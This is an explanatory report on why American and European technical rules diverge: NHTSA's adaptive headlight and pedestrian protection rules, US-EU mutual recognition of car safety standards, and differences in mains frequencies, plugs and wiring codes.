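### Adaptive headlights

An ordinary headlight has a lower beam with a short reach and an upper beam that reaches farther but dazzles anyone in its path. Adaptive headlights use a camera and software to find other vehicles and dim only the part of the beam that would hit them. The driver can see a pedestrian at the roadside whom a lower beam would have left in the dark.

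Europe first permitted adaptive driving beam headlights in 2006. They did not reach American roads, largely because carmakers were unsure whether the US lighting standard, FMVSS No. 108, allowed them. Toyota asked NHTSA to amend the standard in 2013. NHTSA proposed a rule in October 2018 and issued the final rule in February 2022.

In the European approval test, an engineer drives the car through towns and along multi-lane and country roads, at various speeds and in specified traffic. The lights must not cause the driver or others discomfort, distraction or glare, and the engineer judges this by eye. NHTSA considered adopting the European rules but found that the road test lacked "sufficiently objective performance criteria".

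In NHTSA's own test, the car drives on a track towards stationary fixtures fitted with real headlamps or rear lamps from a Toyota Camry, a Ford F-150 pickup and a Harley-Davidson motorcycle. Light meters stand where another driver's eyes or mirrors would be. The test has eight scenarios, on straights and on curves with radii from 85 to 440 metres. The limits are in lux, which measures the light falling on a surface. The car's light may exceed a limit for no longer than a tenth of a second, which allows for bumps in the road and electrical noise in the meters.

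| Distance from the car | Oncoming driver | Driver ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to under 30 m | 3.1 lux | 18.9 lux |
| 30 to under 60 m | 1.8 lux | 18.9 lux |
| 60 to under 120 m | 0.6 lux | 4.0 lux |
| 120 to 220 m | 0.3 lux | no limit |

NHTSA checked whether the test was repeatable by running it ten times with the ordinary lower beams of a Volvo XC90. Of 99 combinations of scenario, distance and meter position, 97 gave the same pass or fail result every time. Engineers have no comparable figures for settling a disagreement about discomfort on a country road.

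The objectivity requirement therefore explains quite well why NHTSA rejected the European road test, but not why it also departed from an American test that was already objective. In 2016 SAE International, an engineering society, published a track test called J3069, with numerical limits based partly on NHTSA's research. SAE designed it so that manufacturers could use the same headlamps, controllers and sensors in Europe and America. When NHTSA repeated the SAE test, the results varied about as little as those from its own test.

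In November 2021, Congress required NHTSA to allow adaptive headlights within two years, and defined them as headlights that meet the 2016 version of the SAE test, J3069. NHTSA concluded that it could still add requirements. It reasoned that any amendment to FMVSS No. 108 must meet the need for safety under the Safety Act, and that courts do not assume Congress has repealed an earlier law unless Congress clearly intended to.

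NHTSA then made the test harder. It drives the car around real curves, whereas J3069 simulates them with fixtures beside a straight track. NHTSA also applies the limits throughout the range instead of at only four distances. J3069 lets a headlight exceed a limit if it gives no more than 125 percent of the light from the car's own lower beam, but NHTSA left out this exception. These are choices about how much proof of safety to demand, and the word "objective" did not require any of them.

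Canadian manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as American ones do, yet, as a trade association told NHTSA, Canadian regulations accept headlights that meet either the European rule or J3069. A self-certifying country can evidently accept the European test. The obstacles in the United States were the wording of the Safety Act and NHTSA's view of what safety required.

#### How bright the beam may be

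The two sides also set different limits on headlamp brightness. American rules limit an upper beam to 75,000 candela per headlamp, a figure that dates from 1978, while UN rules allow 215,000. Candela measure the strength of a light in a given direction. A light of *I* candela puts *I*/*d*² lux on a surface facing it from *d* metres away, so two American headlamps at full strength, 150,000 candela together, give 150,000/220², or about 3.1 lux, at 220 metres. Two European headlamps, at 430,000 candela together, give about the same at 372 metres.

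NHTSA regards 3.1 lux as the amount of upper-beam glare that many state traffic laws implicitly allow, so its track test ends at 220 metres. If the agency had accepted the European limit, a system that failed to detect an oncoming car could have exceeded 3.1 lux for another 150 metres past the end of the test. NHTSA had not developed a longer test and doubted that enough tracks could accommodate one.

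Mercedes told NHTSA that the higher limit could extend forward visibility by 40 percent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, said adaptive headlights needed either the higher limit or no limit to work properly. It noted that investigators had cited glare in only 1 percent of non-daylight crashes in a national survey. Carmakers pointed out that about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in 2016 happened in the dark.

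NHTSA agreed that brighter beams would help on an empty road, but knew of no data showing that this benefit would outweigh the extra glare, and it had turned down similar requests in 1996 and 2009. It also argued that the market would not control glare, because the buyer enjoys the extra light while other drivers are dazzled. That is a reason to have a limit, but not evidence that 75,000 candela is a better one than 215,000. Without good evidence either way, NHTSA kept the old American limit of 75,000.

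#### The petitions of 2022

Twelve organizations, including Toyota, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen, several lighting suppliers and IIHS, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. NHTSA denied every petition in December 2024, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2024).

Much of the argument concerned the strip between the dimmed and bright parts of the beam. NHTSA limits this transition zone to 1 degree, and seven petitioners asked for 4 degrees. Several of them said the overwhelming majority of adaptive headlights sold abroad would fail the 1-degree limit. These systems build the beam from a few overlapping segments that fade into one another. Toyota said only expensive headlights with many separately controlled pixels could comply.

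NHTSA responded with a calculation. At 50 metres, a zone 4 degrees wide covers 50 × tan 4°, or about 3.5 metres, which is wider than a 3-metre lane. When another car approaches on the left, the driver's whole lane at that distance could therefore fall in a zone where the rules require hardly any light. A 1-degree zone would be about 0.9 metres wide at the same distance.

Another dispute was about right-hand curves, where an oncoming car passes through the normally brighter side of an American lower beam. Ford tested a 2021 F-150 whose headlights met the existing standard and measured 4.4 lux at 30 to 60 metres, against the new limit of 1.8. Aiming the headlights 3 inches lower reduced this to 1.1 lux but shortened the driver's view on a straight road by 40 percent. NHTSA replied that a manufacturer could lower only the adaptive beam, and only when needed, or produce that beam from a lamp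 mounted lower on the vehicle.

NHTSA's geometry is sound, but its comparison is incomplete because adaptive headlights are optional. A manufacturer that finds the rule too expensive will fit ordinary headlights, so a driver who would have had a 4-degree transition zone may end up with a lower beam. NHTSA acknowledged the cost but said that some premium models could already comply. It added that the law allows it to set standards that force technology to improve. Whether the rule saves more lives than a looser one depends on how quickly the better headlights reach cheaper cars, which nobody had measured.

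The dispute is hard to explain as protection of domestic producers. Ford and General Motors, like their Japanese and German competitors, had asked for closer alignment with J3069, and the United States had no installed base of adaptive headlights to protect. NHTSA built the new requirements from its existing tables for lower and upper beams. In this way, differences between older rules can carry over to a new technology even when no factory has to change its equipment.

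### Pedestrian protection

The United States did not help write the headlight rule it was asked to follow, but NHTSA worked with the European Union and Japan to develop GTR 9, a 2008 rule on the injuries a car's front end causes to pedestrians. The members of the 1958 Agreement turned GTR 9 into UN Regulation No. 127, while the United States did not propose its own version until September 2024.

American regulators considered rules to protect pedestrians decades ago. In 1981, NHTSA proposed limiting the force of bumpers against pedestrians' legs, but it abandoned the proposal when softer bumpers proved infeasible. In 1991, it was planning a rule to protect pedestrians' heads, but it dropped that too, partly because carmakers said they would have to redesign their vehicles.

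The 2024 proposal covers the head but not the legs. A tester fires a dummy head at the hood at 35 km/h to simulate a car hitting someone crossing the road at 40 km/h. The test uses a 3.5 kg head to represent a six-year-old child and a 4.5 kg head to represent an adult man. Instruments inside the head record its acceleration, which the tester uses to calculate a head injury criterion (HIC). A HIC of 1,000 corresponds to an 11 percent risk of severe or worse brain injury, and a HIC of 1,700 to a 36 percent risk.

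Engines, hinges and other hard parts make it difficult to soften the whole hood. GTR 9 therefore sets the limit of 1,000 for two-thirds of the area and allows up to 1,700 on the rest. The United States and the authorities that apply the UN Regulation disagree about which area the two-thirds refers to.

Suppose a hood has an area of 100 units, and an untested margin around its edge covers 20 of them. NHTSA takes two-thirds of the full 100, so about 67 units must meet the stricter limit. If the calculation starts from the 80 units inside the margin, only about 53 must. Both calculations use two-thirds, but the second lets the manufacturer apply the weaker limit to a fifth of the area that the first holds to the stricter one.

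In 2011, the international carmakers' association, OICA, suggested amending GTR 9 along the lines of the second reading, and the Netherlands took up the proposal later that year. The proposal was inactive for several years, then returned in 2021 as Amendment 3. NHTSA supported neither version, because each would significantly reduce the area subject to the stricter limit. A second change, to how testers choose their target points, could further shrink the test area at the sides of the hood. In 2022, American carmakers' representatives lobbied NHTSA in favour of the amendment.

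The consumer groups had feared roughly this in 1999, that industry would use an international forum to propose weakening a safety rule. NHTSA resisted the proposal. But the groups had not foreseen that the international rule might protect people whom American law left unprotected for many years. The 1998 Agreement allowed that delay because it requires a government that votes for a GTR to start its domestic process, but not to adopt the rule.

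Most cars sold in the United States on international platforms already have hoods designed to meet GTR 9, even though American law hasn't changed to require it, much as the Brussels effect would predict. The effect is weakest for vehicles that manufacturers design mainly for American buyers. Pickups and large sport utility vehicles, which made up about 22 percent of American passenger vehicle sales in 2020, may or may not meet the requirements. Two pickups from the early 2000s stayed within the proposed HIC limit in NHTSA's tests, so their shape alone doesn't make compliance impossible.

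Vehicles with tall front ends are also the best argument for a stricter American version of GTR 9. Their grilles can strike a child's head, but the regulation's head test does not cover the grille, and NHTSA asked for comments on extending the test to that area. This difference between the American and European fleets could justify different rules, but not the lack of an American rule, particularly as American pedestrian deaths rose from 4,739 in 2000 to 6,516 in 2020.

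NHTSA estimated that its proposal would prevent about 67 deaths a year, even after accounting for automatic brakes that detect pedestrians. The proposal would cost about $3 to $4 per vehicle, and its annual benefits would exceed its costs by $481 million to $593 million, depending on the discount rate. Given these figures, the cost of redesigning hoods is a poor explanation for the delay, at least now that so many vehicles already comply.

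NHTSA has moved faster where the Safety Act's requirements for binding standards do not apply, as in its consumer programme for rating new cars. In November 2024 it decided to add pedestrian protection to these ratings. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopts most of the test methods of Euro NCAP, the European counterpart, including its injury limits and scoring, whereas NHTSA rewrote GTR 9 for its binding standard. A poor rating may embarrass a manufacturer but does not keep a car off the market, and such pressure has had limited effect. Only about 70 percent of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-view cameras while these were merely part of the ratings.

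The ratings were due to start with model year 2026, but NHTSA (2025) postponed them by one model year. In February 2026 the regulatory tracker frtracker.app still listed the binding standard as a proposal, with no entry later than November 2024.

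## Why have trade deals not made the two sets of car rules interchangeable?

Aligning American and European car rules one at a time would be slow, since NHTSA took more than eight years to act on Toyota's request for adaptive headlights. Trade negotiators have sought a quicker way through mutual recognition, which would let each side accept cars built to the other's rules without rewriting its own.

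From 2013 to 2016, the United States and the EU discussed making their car rules interchangeable as part of talks on a Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), which ended without an agreement. They promised to do so in a joint statement in August 2025, but in late 2026 a company that wants to sell a model freely in both markets still has to satisfy both sets of rules.

### What the split costs

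The most detailed estimate comes from the car industry. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a Washington lobby group whose members included General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, commissioned *Potential Cost Savings and Additional Benefits of Convergence of Safety Regulations* (2016) from the Center for Automotive Research. The study combines 2014 sales figures with cost data from five carmakers.

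The researchers counted 172 groups of closely related models on sale in both markets. They estimated that extra development and tooling cost $10 million to $15 million a year for each group, or $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion in all. Different parts and materials added $200 per car on nearly 8 million American sales, or another $1.6 billion. The total of $3.3 billion to $4.2 billion comes to $200 to $252 for each of the 16.6 million cars in these groups sold across the two markets.

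These totals are less certain than they look. The companies' answers ranged from about $0.5 million to $25 million a year for development, and from $10 to $300 per car for materials. Luxury carmakers, which design for the world market from the start, tended to report lower costs than mass-market ones. The $200 is also the cost of bringing a European car to the United States, but the calculation applies it to millions of cars from American and Asian companies. The EU exported fewer than 1 million motor vehicles to the United States that year.

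A narrower calculation by the Center for Automotive Research is more convincing. It covers only the 116 groups from American and European companies, and includes material costs only for cars sold outside their home market. The result is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion a year, more than the $1.6 billion that importers paid in tariffs on cars crossing the Atlantic.

The cost per car depends heavily on sales. An average European model sold 23,923 cars a year in the United States, so $10 million of development comes to $418 a car, or $618 with materials. For a model that sells only 2,000, the total is $5,200 a car, and the manufacturer will probably not adapt it for that market. Much of the harm from separate rules therefore falls on buyers whose preferred car is never sold where they live. Recognizing each other's safety rules would not remove all compliance costs, since many manufacturers said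 that meeting the other region's emissions rules could account for half or more of them.

In *Gains from Convergence in US and EU Auto Regulations*, the economists Freund and Oliver (2015) studied trade, using the UN's 1958 Agreement as a natural experiment. Because 41 countries joined the agreement at different times between 1970 and 2013, they could compare changes in a country's car trade with members and non-members after it joined. The Italian Trade Commission, a government export agency, paid for part of their work.

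Freund and Oliver first estimated that joining an agreement on common car rules raised car trade between members by about 23 percent. This estimate is rather uncertain, and countries whose car trade was already growing might have been more likely to join. To check for this, they compared pairs of countries that drive on the same side of the road with pairs that drive on opposite sides. A car for Britain needs a different dashboard and pedals from one for France regardless of the rules, so common rules should increase trade between such countries less. They found practically no effect between countries that drive on opposite sides, and an increase of about 47 percent between those that drive on the same side.

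Freund and Oliver predicted a gain of about 35 percent for an exporter as large as the United States. An earlier study by the consultancy Ecorys for the European Commission, based on a survey of 5,500 firms, had put the gain from aligning American and European rules at only about 10 percent. Ecorys treated different rules as equivalent to a tariff of roughly 26 percent. Freund and Oliver objected that a tariff raises the cost of each car, whereas different rules also impose fixed costs and force companies to make shorter production runs.

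Members of the 1958 Agreement trade under common rules, so we cannot tell from the trade figures what recognition would achieve between countries whose rules still differ. Neither trade estimate includes any injuries that recognition might cause.

### Are the cars equally safe?

Freund and Oliver argued that such injuries were unlikely. They found 15.8 road deaths per 100,000 vehicles in the EU and 13.6 in the United States, a difference that was not statistically significant. But this comparison is a weak test of the rules. After they adjusted for income, their estimate was still compatible with a gap of about three deaths per 100,000 vehicles in either direction, more than a fifth of the American rate. Roads, speeds and seat belt use also affect death rates, and may hide a difference in how safe the cars are.

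The industry set out to produce better evidence. The Alliance told the TTIP negotiators that it would sponsor a study "to demonstrate the equivalence" of the two sets of rules, according to Business Fleet's *Equivalence of U.S. and European Auto Regulations to Be Demonstrated*. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute led the work, with partners in Sweden, France and Britain. Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues published the results in *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (2015) and in a journal article of the same name (2018).

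The researchers took three steps to separate the safety of the cars from the kinds of crashes they were in. If Americans crashed at lower speeds, for example, American cars would have a lower injury rate even if they protected their occupants less well.

1. They collected detailed crash records from the United States and several European countries and applied the same selection rules to all of them. The crashes had injured at least one person and were generally bad enough for a vehicle to need towing. The analysis covered front-seat occupants aged 13 or over in cars from model year 2003 onwards.
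2. They fitted a separate statistical model of injury risk to each fleet. For front and side crashes, the model gives weights to factors such as the change in speed, the direction of impact, the occupant's age and seat belt use. It adds these into a score *s* and converts the score into a probability of serious or fatal injury, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ).
3. They applied both models to both sets of crashes. For each person in the American records, they estimated the risk in that crash with the model for American cars and again with the model for European cars. They then did the same for the European records.

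The table gives the average results. A risk of 0.035 means that 35 out of every 1,000 occupants would suffer a serious or fatal injury.

| Crashes | Risk in US cars | Risk in EU cars | EU minus US | Chance that the gap is within ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, United States | 0.035 | 0.023 | −0.012 | 59% |
| Front and side, Europe | 0.065 | 0.052 | −0.013 | 39% |
| Rollover, United States | 0.071 | 0.128 | +0.057 | 17% |
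| Rollover, Europe | 0.067 | 0.103 | +0.036 | 25% |

European cars did better in front and side crashes, and American cars did better in rollovers. Both results held on both continents.

#### How close is close enough?

The last column of the table uses an idea from drug testing, where regulators ask whether two medicines have sufficiently similar effects. Flannagan and colleagues calculated the chance that the true gap lay between −0.02 and +0.02. For American front and side crashes, the estimated gap follows a normal curve centred on −0.012 with a standard deviation of 0.020, and 59 percent of that curve falls inside the band. Most of the rest lies below it, where European cars are safer by more than 0.02.

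The researchers chose the band as an illustration and left the real limits to negotiation. The band is generous. If American cars have a risk of 0.035, European cars would count as equivalent with a risk anywhere from 0.015 to 0.055. Halving the width of the band would reduce the 59 percent to about 32 percent. Two governments therefore have to agree on how many extra injuries they would tolerate before they can declare their rules equivalent, and they can't get that number from crash data.

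A low percentage in the last column doesn't prove that the gap is large either, because it can also reflect uncertain data. The standard deviation for American rollovers is 0.062, so even if the best estimate of the gap were zero, only about 25 percent of the curve would fall inside the band, not much more than the 17 percent in the table.

The 2015 report by Flannagan and colleagues also compares how well different possible safety gaps between European and American cars fit the data. For front and side crashes in America, gaps of 0.004 to 0.018 in favour of European cars fitted much better than no gap. The evidence that American cars are safer in rollovers was also strong. These results count against the industry's claim that the cars are equivalent, and against any claim that one side's cars are safer in every kind of crash.

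#### The "33 percent safer" figure

In the first row of the table, the risk is about a third lower in European cars than in American ones, which Flannagan and colleagues called "a 33% reduction in risk for EU vehicles". The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which advises EU institutions on road safety, described this as "33% safer" in its *Briefing* (2015) and explained that the figure applied to a European car on American roads in front and side crashes. ETSC's *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety* (2025) repeats the figure without mentioning American roads.

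That omission matters because Europeans need to know how American cars would perform in European crashes. The second row of the table shows that the risk in those crashes is 20 percent lower in European cars than in American cars. By the same calculation, the risk in European cars is 80 percent higher in American rollovers and 54 percent higher in European rollovers. Neither ETSC briefing gives the rollover results.

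Which fleet is safer overall depends on how common rollovers are. With these estimates, European cars would be safer overall in the American crashes if fewer than about 17 percent of the occupants were in rollovers, since 0.012/(0.012 + 0.057) is about 0.17. For the European crashes, the threshold is about 27 percent.

#### What the study left out

The largest omission is pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers had too little data to compare their injuries, although the rules differ most on protecting them. EU law has required pedestrian protection since the mid-2000s, while NHTSA's version is still a proposal. An American pickup could match a European car in every row of the table and still be much more dangerous to someone crossing the road.

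The detailed European records also came from only eight countries, and some other European countries have much lower seat belt use. Drivers on one continent may buy safer cars than the law requires, perhaps because of consumer crash ratings. Pickups and sport utility vehicles are more common in the United States, and the team recommended studying whether this affected the results.

It is also unclear whether the rules caused the differences. American crash tests include dummies without seat belts, so one would expect American cars to protect unbelted occupants well. But in front and side crashes, European cars' advantage was especially large for unbelted occupants. This suggests that part of the gap comes from something other than the regulations, or from a flaw in the data.

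The 2015 report also compares equipment that helps drivers avoid crashes, again with mixed results. To assess headlights, it compares pedestrian deaths in the same morning hour before and after the autumn clock change, when the light differs but people's routines mostly don't. Darkness appeared to increase the risk to pedestrians less in the United States, possibly because American headlights show them better, but the difference could be due to chance. The results for mirrors favoured Europe. American rules require a flat mirror on the driver's side, whereas EU rules allow a curved one, which shows a wider area. Lane-change crashes on that side were relatively more common in the United States, though the European data came only from Britain and Portugal.

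### Why the TTIP talks did not settle it

Officials and carmakers declared the rules equivalent before they had this evidence. ETSC quotes a 2014 paper in which the European Commission's trade department had "little doubt" that the levels of safety were broadly comparable. The Alliance had already called the standards it wanted to align "essentially equivalent". In *The Trans-Atlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP)* (2014), ETSC asked instead for an item-by-item comparison, with common standards raised rather than lowered.

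The Commission carried out two such comparisons, one of seat belt anchorages and one of lighting and mirrors. It judged some requirements equivalent and others not. Neither comparison covered how well the whole car protects people in a crash, which the Michigan study examined.

The researchers finished their report in May 2015, and it became public that September. It appeared on the university's website without a press release. Inside Trade's *U.S., EU Vehicles Do Not Achieve Equivalent Levels Of Safety, Study Finds* described it as a blow to the industry's case for mutual recognition. Gallagher (2015), in *Car industry 'buried report revealing US car safety flaws'*, reported accusations that the sponsors had withheld it. The Alliance and its European counterpart, ACEA, replied that the data had limitations and needed more analysis. That was true, but both groups had been willing to announce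 equivalence on weaker evidence. Bálint, one of the researchers, told Gallagher that immediate recognition of American cars in the EU could lead to more deaths or serious injuries.

The European Transport Safety Council called for negotiators to take car safety out of the talks on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP). TTIP covered far more than cars, and the talks stopped in 2016 amid wider political opposition, so their failure doesn't prove that the EU and the US couldn't have recognized each other's car rules.

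Mutual recognition would not have made any factory replace its equipment, and large carmakers on both sides were asking for it. The cost of switching and the protection of home producers therefore explain little about why the rules stayed separate here. The main obstacle was that regulators are held responsible for deaths on their own roads, and nobody could show them that the other side's cars were as safe.

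Governments could avoid this problem by recognizing only the rules that make little difference to safety. In 2009 the EU proposed at the WTO that countries list the foreign requirements they would accept in place of their own, and the United States responded positively. Freund and Oliver give the example of the small lamps that mark a vehicle's width. American rules require the front lamps to be amber and European rules require them to be white, so no single lamp can meet both rules, but accepting either colour would probably harm nobody.

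The proposal went no further at the WTO. Its benefits would also have been limited, because a manufacturer must still build two versions of a car if even one important pair of rules conflicts. Equivalence is often hardest to prove for the rules that cost the most to reconcile, such as those that shape the car's structure.

### The promise of August 2025

The United States and the EU returned to the subject of car standards in 2025, when the United States threatened a 25 percent tariff on European cars. In a joint statement that August, which was mainly about tariffs, they said they intended to accept each other's car standards. The statement did not change any laws. To carry it out, the EU would have to amend its vehicle approval legislation, and NHTSA would have to justify accepting European standards under the Safety Act.

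ETSC warned in March 2025 that treating American cars as equivalent would be a "catastrophic mistake". Its best argument is that the rules had moved further apart since TTIP. Since July 2024, all new cars in the EU have needed systems that help drivers keep to the speed limit, stay in their lane and brake in an emergency, and that warn drowsy drivers. The Commission expected its new vehicle rules to save more than 25,000 lives by 2038. American law required very few of these features. NHTSA had planned to require automatic emergency braking from 2029, but according to ETSC the Trump administration suspended that rule.

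These requirements also raise a competition problem that crash data cannot resolve. If imported cars may omit equipment that European manufacturers must fit, those manufacturers have good reason to ask for the same exemption. Recognizing American rules could then weaken the EU's own requirements even if few Europeans bought American cars.

ETSC's comparison of road deaths is less persuasive. Deaths fell by 16 percent in the EU after 2013 and rose by 25 percent in the United States, but vehicle rules are only one of many possible causes.

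### Pickups and individual approval

Some American vehicles already reach European roads without meeting the full European rules. Under individual vehicle approval, a national authority can admit a single vehicle after checking it against a much shorter list of requirements. Importers now use this procedure for ordinary pickups, although according to ETSC it was meant for special cases such as rescue vehicles and cars adapted for disabled drivers.

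Nearly 5,000 Ram pickups entered the EU this way in 2023, up from 1,800 in 2019. Imports of the Chevrolet Silverado, another large pickup, rose from 47 in 2022 to 288 in 2023. In January 2025 a Ford dealer in Belgium began selling individually approved F-150s from its showroom.

ETSC wants the EU to close this route. It cites Belgian research in which being hit by a pickup raised a pedestrian's or cyclist's risk of serious injury by 90 percent and of death by almost 200 percent. The Commission said in 2024 that individual approval should serve customized vehicles and genuine one-off imports, not large numbers of mass-market models. Fairness is also an issue, since a company that sells a similar vehicle through normal type approval has to meet many more requirements.

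One argument for keeping the route open is that few vehicles use it. If American-standard vehicles carried 1 percent of the occupants in European front and side crashes, the extra risk of 0.013 in the Michigan study would raise the average by only 0.00013, from a base of 0.052. American exporters can also point out that the EU has promised to recognize their standards, and that closing the only practical route for these pickups would run counter to that promise. The argument from small numbers is reasonable for the people inside the vehicles, but it is weaker for pedestrians, whom the study did not cover, and will weaken further if imports keep growing at these rates.

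The dispute was still open in June 2026, when *Why American Vehicles Like The F-150 May Soon Be Unwelcome In Europe* (Fogel, 2026) reported that the EU was examining changes that could make it difficult or impossible to import full-size pickups. Germany has drafted a change to its approval rules that includes a limit on numbers. In *Monster-Pick-Ups aus den USA auf deutschen Straßen*, the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe says that most of these pickups enter Europe through German individual approvals, and it considers the proposed limit too high.

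In *Can You Drive An American Car In Europe?* (November 2026), Mihalascu found no general European ban on American-market cars but noted that technical requirements can complicate importing one permanently. Fifteen months after the joint statement, the practical argument in Europe was about whether to narrow an existing exception for American vehicles.

### Countries that accept American-standard cars

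Other countries have accepted American-standard cars without asking the United States to accept theirs. In its trade agreement with the United States, South Korea let each carmaker import 25,000 cars a year that met American safety rules instead of Korean ones. The two governments raised this limit to 50,000 in 2018, and in November 2025 South Korea agreed to abolish it. Japan also agreed in 2025 to accept, without further testing, American-made cars certified to American standards.

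Canada's rules already largely match the American ones, but under its trade agreement with the EU, Canada also accepts 17 UN Regulations as alternatives to its own. New Zealand joined the 1958 Agreement in 2002 and, according to Freund and Oliver, also admits cars certified to American rules. Membership of the 1958 Agreement therefore does not in itself legally prevent a country from accepting American cars.

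One-way acceptance is easier to arrange than mutual recognition because only one government has to change its law. When another country accepts cars built to American rules, NHTSA does not have to accept any foreign approvals in return. A country can also offer one-way acceptance as a concession in a wider bargain, as South Korea and Japan did when they wanted lower American tariffs on their exports. Neither had to show that American rules protected its citizens as well as its own did in every kind of crash.

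A smaller market also gains more from accepting a foreign standard, because it gets models that manufacturers would not redesign for so few buyers. The EU would gain less variety from accepting American standards, since most manufacturers already adapt their cars for it, and it would put more people at risk if the cars turned out to be less safe.

South Korea's original quota limited that risk while the country gained experience with the imported cars. European individual approval developed without a comparable EU-wide limit on American pickups, so the number in Germany's draft has become part of the dispute.

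## Why do plugs, wiring codes and electrical safety marks still differ?

American and European car rules remained different even though carmakers redesign their models every few years. Electrical rules also govern equipment that can stay inside walls for decades. A company that sells one kettle in several countries has to match each country's mains supply and sockets, make sure the kettle is safe on the local wiring, and prove that it complies. The IEC has published international standards that cover all these requirements. The differences persist because sockets are expensive to replace, no single American authority can adopt a new wiring code, and the United States and the EU disagree about who may declare that an appliance complies.

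### How supply frequencies became fixed

Mains electricity is alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency, in hertz, is the number of complete cycles per second. Early frequencies came from the design of particular machines. *50Hz Frequency History* traces the history to a generator that the American company Westinghouse built in 1886. It had eight magnetic poles and ran at 2,000 revolutions per minute. Each pair of poles produces one cycle per revolution, so the frequency was 4 × 2,000/60, or about 133 hertz. Manufacturers later settled on lower frequencies, mostly 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe.

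Customers then bought equipment made for their utility's frequency. A simple motor made for 50 hertz runs about 20 percent faster on 60 hertz, and a transformer made for 60 hertz can overheat on 50. A utility that changes its frequency therefore has to deal with its customers' machines as well as its own.

Voltage matters more for a kettle, because a heating element of fixed resistance draws power in proportion to the square of the voltage. On a 230-volt European supply, an American kettle made for 120 volts would draw (230/120)², or about 3.7 times its intended power, and could catch fire. Different plug shapes help prevent this mistake, but a simple travel adapter removes that protection.

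Eastern Japan runs on 50-hertz electricity and western Japan on 60, although one national government has authority over both regions. The split began when Tokyo Electric Light installed 50-hertz generators from the German company AEG in 1895 and Osaka Electric Light installed 60-hertz generators from the American company General Electric two years later.

The purchases of the 1890s only partly explain why Japan's frequency split lasted. *Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression* compares Japan with Germany, where provincial governments had clear plans for the grid, and utilities coordinated with one another. Japanese policy on unifying the frequency was inconsistent, and the prevailing ideology favoured competition between companies. Japan didn't choose one frequency while its grid was small, when doing so would probably have been fairly cheap.

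The earthquake of March 2011 shut down 11 nuclear reactors and made the harm from Japan's split grid obvious. The stations that convert power between the two frequencies could carry only up to 1 gigawatt, according to Tweney's *How a Legacy From the 1800s Is Making Tokyo Dark Today*. That is roughly the output of one large reactor. Scientific American's *Japan's two incompatible power grids make disaster recovery harder* reported that western Japan could produce surplus power but could not send enough of it east. Hitachi, which builds converter equipment, describes the rolling blackouts that followed in parts of the region around Tokyo as unavoidable.

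Even after this, Japan decided to build more converters rather than adopt a single frequency. The IEA's *Japan Electricity Security Policy* describes three stations with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts and a plan to reach 3 gigawatts by 2027. Mitsubishi Electric won a contract for a further 0.3 gigawatts, due in service by the end of March 2028 (Mitsubishi Electric, 2023). Like plug adapters, these converters weaken the case for a common standard.

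### The universal plug

In 1986 the IEC published IEC 60906-1, a standard for a household plug and socket that any country with a supply of up to 250 volts could adopt. The REFIT Platform (2017), a panel that advised the European Commission on simplifying EU law, found that only South Africa and Brazil had adopted it, and only Brazil had altered it. Brazil had used a mixture of plug types, so it had no single established system to give up.

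The IEC has a separate standard, influenced by the American plug, for 125-volt supplies, so even its common system needs two plugs. The IEC (2015) also catalogues, by country, the systems its members use.

The REFIT Platform took up the subject because an Italian who had moved to Britain asked the EU to require IEC 60906-1 everywhere. The EU can bind its members by law and has harmonized the safety rules for most household appliances, but it leaves ordinary plugs and sockets to national legislation. The Platform's stakeholder group advised against changing this. It estimated that a new system would cost €100 billion and create some 700,000 tons of electrical waste, and it expected old and new sockets to coexist for more than 75 years. Most of the 16 governments that commented agreed. One government expected more deaths and electric shocks during the transition, as electricians retrained and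 rewired homes.

These figures are less decisive than they look. The €100 billion total was about €200 for each EU resident at the time, or less than €3 a year over 75 years. The Platform did not show how it calculated the total or quantify the benefits, although one government pointed out that manufacturers would no longer have to make the same product with different plugs.

The better argument against a new plug is that the Platform considered all the existing national systems safe, so Europeans would be paying for convenience. They would also need adapters throughout the transition, and adapters carry risks if people use them permanently. EU countries had issued 18,909 alerts about unsafe products over ten years, of which about 1,000 involved plugs or adapters. However, these products were defective, and a new plug shape would not have made them safe.

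Manufacturers already have a partial solution. The slim two-pin "Europlug" fits most sockets in continental Europe and suits small appliances that need no earth connection. A larger plug, CEE 7/7, fits both German and French sockets. Several governments wanted to bring those two systems closer together, which would avoid most of the cost because this plug already fits both. Britain, Ireland, Malta and Cyprus use a different system with rectangular pins.

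Plugs are the clearest case so far of rules that still differ because of equipment already installed. No important industry needs the differences to protect it from competition, and governments don't claim that their citizens have different safety needs. Replacing the sockets would cost a lot and achieve fairly little.

### Wiring codes

Building wiring has separate rules from plugs and sockets. Most European countries base their national wiring rules on IEC 60364, the IEC's standard for electrical installations in buildings. The United States uses the National Electrical Code (NEC), which the National Fire Protection Association, a private organization, revises every three years.

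IEC 60364 and the NEC have different purposes. IEC 60364 sets out principles and methods of protection, and leaves many choices to the national committees that turn it into rules for electricians. The NEC is a detailed rulebook that a local inspector can enforce, down to how many wires may share a junction box. The United States would therefore have to write an American version of IEC 60364 before it could replace the NEC.

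Some of the technical differences are also hard to reconcile. Earthing gives electricity a safe path if a live wire touches an appliance's metal case. In what the IEC calls a TN system, a metal conductor carries the fault current back to the supply, and the current is normally large enough to trip an ordinary circuit breaker. In a TT system, common in French and Italian homes, the current returns through the soil. If that path has a resistance of 50 ohms, a 230-volt supply drives only 4.6 amperes through it. That would not trip a 16-ampere breaker, so the installation needs a residual current device, which cuts the power when less current returns through the wires than went out.

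IEC 60364 allows fault current to return through either a conductor or the soil. The US National Electrical Code does not let installers rely on the soil for this, so ordinary wiring from a French house could fail an American inspection even if it protected people well.

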